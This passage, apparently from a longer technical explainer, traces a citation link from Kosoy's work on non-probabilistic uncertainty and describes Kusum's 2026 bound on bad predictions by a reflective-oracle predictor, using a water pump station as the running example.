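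The connection is weak, however, because Kosoy's post is one of nine works cited for the idea that a model can list a person's possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The others come from mathematics, computer science and robotics, and some date from the 1980s. One is a 2013 paper on sets of probabilities by Samantha Leung and Joseph Halpern, and Halpern is also an author of the framework paper.

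More importantly, the chain does not preserve the focus on logical uncertainty. Kosoy's 2017 theorem deliberately leaves aside how much computation the forecaster needs. It deals with aspects of the world that nobody can assign a probability to, such as the opponent's choice of digits, not facts that a longer calculation would settle. Its proof method comes from logical induction, but it addresses a different problem. In the pump example, it could help with uncertainty about the weather or about an operator who might override the controller, but it would not help check the controller's code.

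Researchers are still extending this work. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an ideal predictor that has access to a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs. The predictor competes with strategies that predict only some of the digits in a sequence. To compare them, Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the strategy where it makes a prediction and copies the ideal predictor everywhere else. Let q be the probability that this hypothesis gives to the digit that actually comes next, and p the probability that the ideal predictor gives it. At every point in any sequence,

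sum of ln(q/p) over all digits so far ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the hypothesis, given the predictor's forecasts, and C is a constant that is the same for every such hypothesis.

Suppose the strategy is "every second digit repeats the one before" and this is always true. Then q is 1 on those digits. The other digits add nothing to the sum, because there q equals p. The sum rises by at least ln 2 each time the predictor gives a repeated digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most K + C times, however long the sequence is.

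This result is more like a harm bound than anything in logical induction, because it limits the total number of bad predictions instead of only guaranteeing that they eventually stop. Kusum also proves that if a true model gives lower and upper limits for the probability of the next digit, the predictions almost surely approach that range. But no ordinary program can provide a reflective oracle. The limit on bad predictions also does not specify when they will occur, and for the station, one at the wrong time could cause a flood.
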